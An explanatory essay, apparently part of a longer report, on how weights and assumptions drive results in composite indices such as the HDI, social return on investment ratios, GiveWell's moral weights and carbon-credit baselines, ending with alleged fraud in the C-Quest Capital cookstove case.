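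HDI(σ) = (⅓H^(1 − 1/σ) + ⅓E^(1 − 1/σ) + ⅓Y^(1 − 1/σ))^(1/(1 − 1/σ))

The parameter σ sets how easily one attribute can replace another. The formula approaches the arithmetic mean as σ becomes very large, and the geometric mean as σ approaches 1. As σ approaches 0, only the lowest score counts, which is the Rawlsian rule applied to attributes instead of people. All members of the family have weights of one third, so the weights alone can't show which member is being used.

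If any score in a product is zero, the whole index is zero. Fleurbaey accepts this only where the zero marks a catastrophe so bad that nothing else matters, and he asks index builders either to argue for their zeros or to test other values. He also thinks the problem is easy to exaggerate. When the scores are added, a small rise in one always raises the HDI by a third of that rise. When they are multiplied and the other two scores are 0.5, he calculates that the HDI rises by less than three times the rise in the score unless that score is below 0.02. But Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.012, within the range he treats as extreme, and a small rise in it lifted the HDI by about four times that rise.

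### Declared weight and actual influence

Index builders often choose weights by asking experts how important each indicator is. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) points out that this is a mistake in a weighted sum, where weights set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another. An indicator's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely it varies and how closely it moves with the others.

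They measure influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For an index I and an indicator x:

S = Var(E[I | x]) / Var(I)

E[I | x] is the average index value among countries that share a given value of x. S is close to 0 if those averages hardly vary, and close to 1 if they vary almost as much as the index itself, in which case x alone is nearly enough to predict a country's rank. Equivalently, S is the share of the index's variance expected to disappear if every country had the same x.

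Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each, publications account for 78% of the variance in the index. The dean can fix that by rescaling all three to the same variance. But if people who teach well also tend to do more administration, with a correlation of 0.7, then S is 0.66 for both teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching.

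The 2009 HDI had four indicators, and Paruolo and colleagues calculated S for each across 142 countries:

| Indicator | Declared weight | Correlation ratio S |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
| Income per head | 33% | 0.84 |

Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but slightly more influence. The average correlation between pairs of indicators was 0.74, so they ranked the countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

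The mismatch was worst in the Sustainable Society Index, which gave its two heaviest components, sustainable use of resources and sustainable world, a weight of two sevenths each. Holding sustainable use of resources constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, while holding sustainable world constant would have removed less than a tenth. Some components were negatively correlated, so they partly cancelled out when added. The index's developers discussed the problem with the researchers and produced a considerably better version in 2010.

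Some index builders may not be able to find usable weights that give each indicator its declared importance. Paruolo and colleagues looked for such weights in five indices. In four of them, the only solution included negative weights, which would lower a country's score when it improved on those indicators.

They also suggest that a government could use S to decide where to intervene. This use needs care because S describes how indicators currently move together across countries. A government that enrols more children without making anyone richer or healthier gets credit only for enrolment, at its declared weight of 11%. S is the better guide to why Norway ranks above Niger, but the exchange rate is better for predicting what someone will do to raise a score.

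### How often the weights change the answer

If weights can make almost no difference in a famous index, disputes about them may often not matter. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) gives a way to check. Someone first decides which sets of weights are admissible. A comparison between two countries is then robust if no admissible set reverses it.

In the strictest version, every set of weights is allowed, including those that put all the weight on one attribute. One country then ranks above another under all of them only if it does at least as well on every attribute. If it does worse on even one, putting all the weight on that attribute reverses the ranking.

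Foster and colleagues applied this test to the 2004 HDI, which covered 177 countries and therefore 15,576 pairs. The order of the two countries stayed the same under every possible set of weights in 10,875 pairs, or 69.8%. When they ran a milder version that kept each weight between 25% and 50%, the share rose to about 92%.

In these comparisons, a country that leads on every attribute still leads if someone stretches a scale, moves a minimum, takes logarithms or multiplies instead of adding. But robustness to weights doesn't protect against a change of indicators, so it doesn't extend to the differences in scope and measurement that divide ESG raters.

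The size of a lead is a poor guide to its robustness. In 2004 Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead on all three attributes, so no weights could reverse its lead. Canada beat Ireland on health, and moving five percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two attributes was enough to put Canada ahead. The 2012 version of *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* expresses this as a number:

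r = lead / (lead + largest gap in the other direction)

For Ireland over Canada, the lead is 0.006 and the gap on health is 0.037, so r is about 0.14, and the ranking holds until the weights have moved about 14% of the way towards a single attribute. For Australia over Sweden, r is 1. With equal weights, the funder prefers A to B by 0.05 and the opposing gap on income is 0.3, so r is again about 0.14.

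Seth and McGillivray later objected to letting a single attribute have all the weight, since such an index no longer combines anything. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (2018), they propose agreeing on a minimum and maximum for each weight instead. With three attributes and weights between one sixth and one half, checking six sets of weights is enough to tell whether a comparison holds for all permitted weights, because the gap between two weighted sums is smallest at a corner of the permitted region. People still have to agree on the limits, but that should be easier than agreeing on exact weights.

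Comparisons in other indices depend far more on the choice of weights than those in the HDI. The 2008 Index of Economic Freedom combines ten attributes, and only 6.5% of its comparisons hold under every set of weights. For the 2008 Environmental Performance Index, the figure is 47.4% when the index is divided into two broad components, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten.

Foster and colleagues trace these differences to how closely the attributes agree. With two attributes and no ties, the share of fully robust comparisons is (1 + τ)/2, where τ (Kendall's tau) is the share of pairs that both attributes rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The two environmental components were almost unrelated, with a τ of −0.05, so about half of the comparisons were fully robust. For pairs of HDI components, τ ranged from 0.55 to 0.66.

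Foster and colleagues prove that adding copies of an existing attribute doesn't change how robust an index is to its weights, provided that the attribute's total weight stays the same. Adding attributes that carry new information lowers it sharply. If attributes were unrelated, a quarter of comparisons would hold whatever the weights with three attributes, and about 0.2% with ten. An index is therefore most robust when its attributes are nearly redundant, but then one of them alone would give almost the same ranking. Social impact indices have many attributes because people think that no single one is enough.

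### Where attributes pull apart

The HDI results are consistent with those for ESG ratings, where weights account for only about 6% of the disagreement. In both cases, a high score on one attribute tends to go with high scores on the others, so changing the weights changes little. In the HDI this is mostly because people in richer countries really are healthier and better educated, while in ESG ratings some of the correlation may come from the rater effect.

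The 6% for ESG ratings and the 69.8% for the HDI are also averages over all the data, including many easy comparisons. Most of the HDI's 15,576 pairs compare a country with one that is much richer or poorer. Among the ten highest-scoring countries in 2004, the ranking held under every set of weights in only four of 45 comparisons, and under the milder test in fewer than half. People who use an index to make a choice usually face close comparisons like these. Shortlisted programmes tend to have different strengths, since those that are worse on every count have already been ruled out.

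Economists use the term Pareto frontier for the set of options in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. No option on the frontier beats another on every attribute, so changing the weights can reverse the ranking of any two. A careful decision-maker who has discarded every dominated option is therefore left with the choices that depend most on the weights, and anyone who can set the weights has considerable room to favour the option they prefer.

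A government's spending choices are often of this kind even when its country's HDI rank is secure. Health and income rise together across countries, but within one year's budget a clinic and a road compete for the same money. If Zimbabwe's finance ministry had set out in 2010 to raise the country's HDI as cheaply as possible, that correlation would not have helped it choose between them. Under the HDI formula, the road would have been the better choice unless the clinic could add a year to life expectancy for about the cost of raising everyone's income by 51 cents.

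## Social return ratios and how assumptions multiply

UNDP never stated what a year of life was worth in the HDI, so Ravallion had to work it out. An analyst who calculates a social return ratio picks a price for each outcome directly, in money. When a charity reports four pounds of social value for every pound spent, someone has counted its outcomes, priced them, deducted what the charity didn't cause and divided by the cost:

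ratio = N × V × (1 − deadweight) × (1 − share due to others) × (1 − displacement) / cost

N is the number of people who achieve the outcome, and V is the money value of the outcome for one person. Deadweight is the share of outcomes that would have happened without the project. The share due to others, which practitioners call attribution, is the share that other organisations and people caused. Displacement is the share that the project took from someone else, as when a trainee gets a job that another applicant would have got.

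For a project with several outcomes, the analyst calculates one such product for each, adds them up and divides the total by the cost. If an outcome lasts for years, the analyst reduces the value of later years twice, once because the effect fades (drop-off) and once because a benefit next year counts for less than a benefit today (discounting).

### One job scheme, two verdicts

Suppose a job scheme costs £250,000 and places 100 people in work, and the analyst values each placement at £10,000. (These numbers are invented.) That makes £1 million before deductions. Two analysts then read the same records:

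| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Deadweight | 20% | 60% |
| Share due to others | 10% | 40% |
| Displacement | 0% | 20% |
| Share of value left | 72% | 19.2% |
| Social value | £720,000 | £192,000 |
| Ratio | 2.88 | 0.77 |

The scheme returns nearly three times its cost in the first analysis and less than its cost in the second. No single disagreement explains the reversal. If the first analyst adopted only the second's deadweight figure, the ratio would still be 1.44, and either of the other two changes alone would reduce it less. The three disagreements reduce the ratio by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.25, which multiply to 3.75.

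One analyst usually chooses all three deductions, and an analyst who likes the project may err in its favour each time, much as an ESG analyst may mark up a favoured company in every category. Such errors compound, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

Changing a deduction affects the ratio more when the deduction is already large. Raising deadweight from 20% to 30% cuts the ratio by an eighth, while raising it from 80% to 90% halves it. So the ratio is most sensitive to the deadweight estimate for projects whose clients would mostly have done well anyway.

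The assumed duration of the benefit can also change the verdict. If £10,000 is the value of one year in work, and the analyst counts three years with a quarter of the benefit lost each year and a discount rate of 3.5%, both ratios rise by a factor of 2.25. The second analyst's ratio rises to 1.7, which changes the result from failure to success, and the first analyst's rises to 6.5.

Analysts often choose the deductions from a short list. NIAA's *Appendix 5. SROI Filters*, from the Australian agency that reported the 6:1 ratio for a youth programme, has five bands for the share due to others (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). The deduction is 50% if others had a role "to some extent" and 75% if they had a "significant role". Replacing the first phrase with the second halves the value of the outcome, and two careful people would probably not always choose the same phrase.

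Better evidence could narrow the range. Krlev, Münscher and Mülbert (2013), in *Social Return on Investment (SROI)*, examined studies published between 2002 and 2012. A later review of public health projects, *Social Return on Investment (SROI) methodology to account for value for money*, reproduces their twelve quality criteria. Two of these concern deadweight, namely whether the study had a control group and whether it observed people before and after the project. The others cover matters such as documentation, valid indicators and valid money values. A study could therefore meet most of the criteria and still rely on a guess about deadweight, which, like the baseline of a carbon project, nobody can observe directly.

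### Where the money values come from

Some values are market prices or savings to the state, such as unemployment benefit no longer paid. Most of what a charity does has no such price, so analysts infer one from people's choices. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) describes two common methods for valuing a lower risk of death. Revealed preference studies use real decisions, such as how much extra pay people need to take a more dangerous job. In stated preference studies, researchers ask people how much they would pay to cut their risk of death by, say, 1 in 10,000.

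Wellbeing valuation starts instead from surveys of life satisfaction. The analyst estimates how much satisfaction rises with an outcome (c) and how much it rises with the logarithm of income (b). The value of the outcome is the extra income that would raise satisfaction by the same amount. For someone with income y:

b × ln(y + V) = b × ln(y) + c, so V = y × (e^(c/b) − 1)

For someone with an income of £20,000, an outcome that raises satisfaction by half a point on a ten-point scale is worth about £13,000 a year if b is 1 and about £34,000 if b is 0.5. A lower b means a weaker link between income and satisfaction, which makes everything other than income look more valuable in money. That link is hard to estimate because health, family and temperament affect both earnings and satisfaction. Under the second analyst's deductions, the job scheme would break even if b is 1 and have a return ratio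 of 2.6 if b is 0.5.

British government guidance sets a standard value of £13,000, in 2019 prices, for one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If analysts all use £13,000, their ratios will be more comparable, even if the figure is wrong.

### Whether published ratios can be compared

Pathak and Dattani (2014), in *Social return on investment*, found that analysts apply the method in very different ways, which makes comparisons between projects less reliable. Researchers could test this directly by giving several analysts the records of one project and comparing their ratios, much as Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' ratings of the same companies.

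In October 2015, Daniel Fujiwara, an economist at the consultancy Simetrica, published a more basic critique, *The Seven Principle Problems with SROI*. It drew on ethics, economics and statistics, and many of its points had parallels in older disputes about cost-benefit analysis. Social Value UK (2015), a membership body that promotes the method, welcomed the paper but noted that it was not a line-by-line critique of the body's own seven principles.

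If cost-benefit analysis, the older method, has the same problems, they are no reason to single out social return ratios for criticism. But a finance ministry can require every department to use the same discount rate and the same value for a life saved, whereas charities commission their own social return studies and can choose their own values.

Defenders also reply that the ratio is meant for managing one project, not for ranking many. This is partly right. Suppose the job scheme places 120 people next year at the same cost. The first analyst's ratio rises from 2.88 to 3.46 and the second's from 0.77 to 0.92, so both see a 20% improvement. As long as the deductions stay fixed, errors in them don't affect the trend. But if the manager found the extra 20 placements by recruiting people who would have got jobs anyway, deadweight has risen while each analyst's figure for it has not, and the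 errors no longer cancel out.

The reply is much weaker as a description of how people use the ratio. *The social return on investment model* (2022), a systematic review, traces the method to the mid-1990s and the Roberts Enterprise Development Fund, a philanthropic investor in the United States with a portfolio of social enterprises. According to Vik (2016), in *What's So Social About Social Return on Investment?*, quantitative social accounting is prominent because many investors prefer metrics that are simple and look robust and comparative. Some analysts who carry out these studies say one of the method's main merits is that it helps with allocating resources. Even a funder who uses a ratio to decide on a single grant is comparing that grant with other uses of the money.

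### The impact multiple of money

Impact investors, who want a social benefit as well as a profit, openly use a similar ratio to choose between companies. The Rise Fund, set up by the private equity firm TPG, developed the impact multiple of money with the consultancy Bridgespan. In simplified form:

multiple = expected social value × risk adjustment × ownership share / investment

The risk adjustment is a percentage that is lower when the evidence is weak or comes from a different setting. Suppose a training company expects to create £10 million of social value over five years, and a fund pays £1 million for 30% of it. With a risk adjustment of 60%, the multiple is 1.8. Rise has used 2.5 as its minimum, so it would turn this company down. At 85%, the multiple would be 2.55 and the company would pass. The fund can also count social value it expects after selling its stake, which adds a forecast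 about a period when it will no longer be monitoring the company.

The ownership share divides the company's social value so that two investors don't both claim all of it, but it doesn't measure what the investment changed. If another buyer would have paid the same £1 million, the fund's money made almost no difference to the trainees, but the multiple is still 1.8. Deadweight applies to capital as well as to services, and the formula has no term for it.

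### GiveWell's published weights

GiveWell recommends programmes to donors, and large sums follow its estimates. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. GiveWell's calculation resembles a social return ratio, but it prices outcomes in units of value instead of money, and it publishes the prices. It calls them moral weights, and these are the main ones on its list as updated in July 2025:

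| Outcome | Moral weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Sparing someone lifelong disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Saving a newborn's life | 84 |
| Saving a forty-year-old's life | 86 |
| Saving a five-year-old's life | 134 |

GiveWell has changed these numbers a good deal. In early 2019, when they came mainly from its staff's personal values, a child's death counted for 48 and an adult's for 85. The research organisation IDinsight then surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya, as it describes in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. The respondents put more value on averting deaths than the staff had, and much more on young children's lives relative to adults'. GiveWell raised both figures to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to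 compare deaths at different ages. Its present age curve gives 60% weight to their answers, 30% to years of life lost and 10% to one staff member's views.

Surveys can't fully settle the exchange rate between lives and income, because many people refuse to give one. When IDinsight repeated the exercise in 2025, about a quarter of the Kenyan sample said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of extra cash recipients. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, new techniques intended to make such hypothetical answers more realistic did not make them more consistent. Taken literally, a refusal puts an infinite weight on a child's life, and a single infinite answer makes the average infinite. An analyst can drop the refusals, cap them or use the median, but each option involves another judgement about values.

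GiveWell says that its approach rests on ad hoc projects and lacks a clear rationale. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says in GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* that the questions involved are philosophical and have no clear true answers. Publishing the weights lets readers find out which conclusions depend on them, though it doesn't make the weights correct.

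GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double consumption for about 15 people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children or prevent two children from dying of malaria. GiveWell assigns 116 units to averting a malaria death under the age of five, so the three options are worth about 15, 240 and 232 units. Clubfoot and malaria are nearly tied, and raising the weight on a child's death by 4% would put malaria ahead. Cash would overtake malaria only if consumption were worth more than 15 times as much as GiveWell assumes. These figures leave out side benefits, including the effects of cash on recipients' neighbours, but the gap between cash and the other two options is wide.

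Other income programmes come much closer. GiveWell calculates that doubling the weight on consumption would double the value of a livelihoods programme, meaning one that aims mainly to raise incomes. It would also add about 20% to a life-saving programme, since children who avoid disease tend to earn more later. A livelihoods programme now at 6 times the value of cash and a life-saving programme now at 10 times would both reach 12. (The calculation holds the value of cash fixed. If that doubled too, both would stand at 6, still level.)

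In September 2025 GiveWell began to act on this. It now judges livelihoods programmes as if saving a life were worth about 50 times as much as doubling someone's income for a year, instead of the usual 100, and planned to spend up to $10 million on them in the first year. Its other grants keep the standard weights. Anyone certain of either ratio could do more good by moving money between livelihoods programmes and the other grants. The split makes more sense as a hedge between donors who disagree, and $10 million is less than 3% of what GiveWell directed in 2024.

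In *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost effectiveness*, Ghenis rebuilt GiveWell's November 2025 models for six charities so that users can change any number and see how the ranking changes. He reports that the ranking stays the same if the weight on deaths under five is doubled or if all ages are weighted equally, but his own figures suggest otherwise. The table takes each charity's best location and applies the percentage changes he gives, with a 15% fall for the child-focused charities under equal weights. It leaves deworming unchanged, on the assumption that the weight on deaths doesn't affect its value, which he bases on later earnings.

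| Charity and location | Multiple of cash benchmark | Under-five weight doubled | Equal weights for all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller (vitamin A), Niger | 79 | 158 | 67 |
| New Incentives (vaccination), Sokoto | 39 | 77 | 33 |
| Deworm the World, Kenya | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Against Malaria Foundation (nets), Guinea | 23 | 46 | 19 |
| Malaria Consortium (medicine), Chad | 15 | 30 | 13 |
| GiveDirectly (cash), Mozambique | 4 | 4 | 4 |

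Doubling the weight on child deaths moves malaria nets above deworming, and equal weights move vaccination below deworming. Ghenis is right about the charities that mainly prevent child deaths, because changing the weight on those deaths scales their values together, but the order changes between charities that save lives and those that raise incomes.

New evidence has sometimes changed the estimates much more than new weights have. When GiveWell revised its weights in 2020, three life-saving charities looked 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to cash transfers. When it re-examined GiveDirectly's cash transfers in 2024, it concluded that they were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. Studies had found fewer infant deaths in households that received cash, and gains for neighbours when recipients spent it locally. The gains for neighbours are the opposite of displacement,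 and the social return formula counts them only if an analyst enters a negative deduction. GiveWell remains unsure whether the result from western Kenya holds elsewhere.

The same goes for deadweight, which in Ghenis's model is the share of people who would have received the service anyway. New Incentives pays families in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. Without the payment, 68.5% of the children in Sokoto and 88% in Gombe would have been vaccinated. The programme can therefore be credited with 31.5% of children in Sokoto and 12% in Gombe, which accounts for a factor of 2.6 in the gap between the two states' multiples of 39 and 10. If the true figure for Gombe were six percentage points higher, at 94%, the programme there would be worth half as much.

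## Carbon credits and the unobservable baseline

Assessors of carbon projects all count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and official rates convert other greenhouse gases into that unit, so there are no weights to argue over. Assessors still often disagree, because the number of credits depends largely on the baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe.

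### How a project earns credits

A crediting programme such as Verra, which runs the largest voluntary scheme, approves methods for calculating emission reductions. A project developer picks a method and uses it to set the baseline, then runs the project and monitors its actual emissions. An outside auditor checks the developer's documents against the method. The programme then issues credits in a registry, a ledger that records who holds each credit and who has used it.

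Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, write the calculation as:

reductions = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

Leakage means emissions a project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers move to the next valley. A project's reductions count only if the project is additional, meaning it would not have gone ahead without money from credits. A wind farm that investors would have built anyway may replace a lot of coal, but its credits represent no reduction.

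In an invented example, a developer protects a forest that holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The developer predicts that 1,000 hectares would be lost this year without protection, and satellite images show that 400 were. Ignoring leakage, the project earns credits for the other 600 hectares, or 300,000 tonnes. If the developer had predicted a loss of 2,000 hectares, the project would have earned credits for 800,000 tonnes with the same actual losses.

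Doubling the prediction therefore multiplies the credits by 2.67. For any forest, the multiplier is:

2 + hectares lost / (hectares predicted − hectares lost)

Doubling the prediction always more than doubles the credits if any forest disappears, and the multiple is largest for the projects that protect least. If the forest had lost 800 hectares, doubling the prediction would have raised the credits sixfold, from 100,000 to 600,000.

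Suppose that, without the project, the forest would have lost 500 hectares instead of the 400 it did lose. The project then saved 100 hectares, or 50,000 tonnes. One credit in six is real under the lower prediction and one in sixteen under the higher. The satellite images are the same in both cases, so no amount of monitoring inside the forest would show which prediction was better.

### Four approved methods for one forest

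Most projects that earn credits by avoiding deforestation have used one of four methods approved by Verra. All four rely on a reference region, usually a larger area whose past deforestation is used to estimate what would have happened in the project area without the project. Two generally require features of the region such as slope and elevation to be within 10% of the project area's values. Another allows differences of up to 30%, and the fourth sets no numerical limit.

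The developer then projects past deforestation forward, and can often choose between using an average and a trend. In the two most popular methods, the developer draws a risk map of the region and assigns the predicted clearing to the riskiest patches first. Only clearing that falls inside the project's boundary counts towards its baseline. Different algorithms produce contradictory maps that are equally acceptable, and the developer earns more from a map that places the high-risk patches inside the boundary.

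In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) applied the main assumptions of all four methods to the same four certified projects. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. In the invented forest, a 14-fold increase in the baseline, from 500 to 7,000 hectares, would raise the credits from 50,000 to 3.3 million. Four projects are too few to establish a typical gap, but a developer clearly had a lot of room to choose a baseline without breaking any rule.

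### How many credits are real

Probst and colleagues compared the reductions that developers claimed with those that researchers found using experiments, control groups or other outside evidence. They collected 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects, and used another 51 studies of similar efforts that earned no credits to help interpret the results. The credited projects and others of the same kinds accounted for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by then.

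They estimate that less than 16% of these credits represent real reductions. (Their rounded totals, with 812 million unreal credits out of 972 million, give slightly more.) The share varies a great deal by type of project:

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | None detectable | Investors would probably have built the wind farms anyway |
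| Improved forest management, United States | None detectable | Owners who already logged little signed up |
| Efficient cookstoves | 10.8% | Developers overstated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16.4% | Plants produced more gas in order to destroy it |
| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | Baselines were too high |
| Destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product | 68.3% | As for SF6, but less extreme |

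The wind farms failed on additionality. Credits bring in little compared with electricity sales, so they rarely determine whether a bank will lend. Researchers found that about half of the credited wind farms in India were more attractive investments than some built without credits.

The American forests show how over-crediting can arise even when the baseline is right on average. Suppose half the landowners in a region would log 1% of their trees a year and half would log 3%, and everyone gets a baseline of 2%. The light loggers can earn credits by carrying on as before, while the heavy loggers must cut back by a third before they earn any. If mostly light loggers join, the programme pays for very little change. In California's programme, the land that owners enrolled had for decades been logged less than the average land used to set the baseline.

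One of the cookstove studies was a randomised trial in India that gave 96 of 187 households an efficient stove. Researchers detected no difference in wood use between the two groups. Of the households with a new stove, 40% also kept using the old one, and some may have cooked larger meals. Developers usually estimate stove use through simple surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants. A method that meters stove or fuel use directly had the lowest risk of over-crediting.

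HFC-23 should be an easy case, since a factory has no commercial reason to destroy the gas without credits or regulation. Destroying it did produce the best credits in the comparison. But a factory can earn more credits by making more waste gas, and two plants produced less of it in periods when they couldn't claim credits. At Russian plants, SF6 output jumped to as much as 85 times the standard values once more waste earned more credits. These operators produced extra pollution to be paid for removing it, which goes further than choosing a favourable forecast.

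The overall figure of 16% is less precise than it looks. More than four fifths of the 2,346 projects are wind farms in China and India. Probst and colleagues counted the Chinese ones as achieving nothing because the study of them found no significant effect, which doesn't show that there was none. But they also left out forests that later burn down and reductions that two projects both claim, so the true share could be lower as well as higher. They had no suitable studies for several large kinds of project, including landfill gas. The finding that most credits in the sample overstate their effect seems much more reliable than the exact percentage.

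### What happened to the forests

Later evaluations, which covered only avoided-deforestation projects, separate two questions that public criticism tended to conflate: whether the projects protected forest, and whether they protected as much as claimed.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 early projects. Each evaluation compared deforestation in a project with deforestation on unprotected land that had similar characteristics, such as slope, forest cover and travel time. In 36 of the 44 projects, deforestation was lower than on the matched land. The difference was statistically significant in only 12, so we can't say with confidence which of the others worked. But if none of the projects had any effect, only about half would show lower deforestation by chance, far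 fewer than 36.

The same projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5. The largest issuers dominate that total, and without the nine biggest, the ratio falls to about 4.0. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru protected more forest than they claimed.

According to the German research centre iDiv, a 2025 study in *Science* examined 66 units from 52 projects in 14 countries, using a similar kind of matched control. Deforestation was significantly lower than expected in 21 units and higher than in the controls in 11. Only 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets. The researchers estimated that 13.2% of tradable credits were backed by evidence of avoided deforestation. By the end of 2022, companies and individuals had used 127 million credits to offset their emissions, more than three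 times the roughly 35 million that were likely to be real.

Therefore, about 25% of forest credits were real according to Probst and colleagues, 13% according to the *Science* study and 9% according to the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues. These estimates aren't independent, because the samples overlap and the synthesis draws on some of the same evaluations as Probst and colleagues. But by all three estimates, most of the credits were unjustified.

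Carbon evaluators agree much less about individual projects. Probst and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.4 between two research teams' evaluations of the same 26 projects. The average correlation between ESG ratings is 0.54. With 26 projects, the uncertainty around 0.4 runs from about 0 to 0.7, so carbon evaluators may not agree less than ESG raters. But the two teams were measuring one attribute in one unit, had no stake in the credits, and still ranked the projects quite differently. Probst and colleagues suggest that this may be because the teams built their control groups in different ways.

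### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues also tried to trace the excess to its sources, much as Berg and colleagues decomposed ESG ratings. For 17 projects with enough data, developers claimed to have prevented the loss of a median 0.95% of the forest a year, while the median independent estimate was 0.18%. The researchers replaced the independent inputs with the developers' inputs one at a time to see how each changed the estimate.

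The developers' reference regions accounted for 57% of the gap and their forecasting models for about 78%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the developers' forest maps seem to have detected less clearing than the independent maps, which lowered the baseline. The split is rough because the forecasting share is whatever the other steps left unexplained, and changing the order of the steps might change the shares.

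One project in Peru shows the problem with the reference regions. It used land just outside its boundary, which people could reach in an average of 13.8 hours, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. That land was 78% forested, compared with 95% for the project, and loggers and farmers had already begun clearing the more accessible land. Across the 17 projects, reference regions lost about 1.7 times as much forest as the matched land, although with so few projects the difference wasn't statistically significant.

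### The industry's objections

Some people in the industry reject these findings. One objection is that independent evaluators used global satellite maps, which miss clearing that a project's own maps would detect. If the maps missed clearing on the control land, the projects would look less useful than they were. Swinfield and colleagues checked this inside 36 project areas and found that the global map showed more loss than the developers' maps, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. They couldn't repeat the check in the reference regions, where developers rarely report deforestation, but they see little reason for the error to reverse there.

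The industry also objects that evaluations contradict one another. The correlation of 0.4 supports this objection for individual projects, and a buyer can't use either study alone to grade a particular project with much confidence. But the two teams found that only 10.5% and 18.5% of the credits for those 26 projects were real, so neither study supports the number of credits issued.

A harder objection is that evaluators overlook local factors that affect both where developers put projects and how much forest disappears. If developers chose forests that were in more danger than they looked, matching on slope and travel time would miss the danger. The University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* calculates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the gap. Its benchmark is accessibility, one of the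 strongest known causes of deforestation. For many projects, the hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong.

That answer covers many projects, but not all of them. Swinfield and colleagues concede that travel time to healthcare in 2019 is an imperfect proxy for the value of land, since a town with a clinic may have no sawmill and most of the projects began before 2019. Projects may also have pushed clearing onto the control land. The control land would then have lost more forest than it otherwise would, and the evaluations would have overstated the projects' benefits.

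### Why audits let the credits through

Down To Earth's *Discredited again* reports that developers hire and pay the auditors who check their projects, and that the programmes earn fees that depend on how many credits they certify. An auditor who rejects too many claims may lose clients, and a programme that issues fewer credits loses income. Buyers could in principle demand stricter checks, but a company that wants to announce that it has offset its emissions gains little from learning that its credits didn't offset them.

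An independent audit tests whether the developer followed the method, so it offers limited protection against an inflated baseline. If approved methods can give baselines that differ by a factor of 14, a scrupulous auditor could pass both the highest and the lowest. Swinfield and colleagues found that most projects could have reached a more credible figure with another approved method or different settings. Developers earn more from a high baseline, so their errors tend to be on the high side. If they chose among methods at random, the errors would partly cancel out across the market.

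This need not involve dishonesty. Madhavapeddy (2026), who co-authored the synthesis, writes in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* that developers' choices leaned towards over-crediting "sometimes inadvertently". A developer who believes in a project may find the more alarming forecast more convincing.

UCLA's *New assessment calls for stronger standards in forest carbon credit market* reports that researchers scored 20 North American forest protocols and found most too weak to ensure high-quality credits, partly because they leave so much to the developer's discretion.

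Competition on price makes this worse. If protecting the hypothetical forest costs $1 million, a developer who claims the 50,000 real tonnes must charge $20 a tonne to break even. One who claims 300,000 can charge $3.33, and one who claims 800,000 can charge $1.25. A buyer who compares prices per tonne will choose the most inflated credit. *Carbon credit markets*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, reports that most of the 20 largest corporate buyers consistently relied on cheap, low-quality credits between 2020 and 2023.

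### The C-Quest Capital case

In October 2024 American authorities brought what the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) calls the first federal cases over fraud in the voluntary carbon market. The cases concerned C-Quest Capital (CQC), which distributed cookstoves in Africa and Southeast Asia. The alleged scheme generated about six million credits.

In *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York allege that surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed about half the reductions that the company had anticipated. They say that the chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, called this a disaster, that Tridip Goswami, who ran the carbon accounting team, then told colleagues that the only option left was "to 'revise' the survey results", and that an outsider filled in false forms to match. Prosecutors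 also allege that staff repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working. Such repairs would make a sample useless for judging the thousands of stoves outside it.

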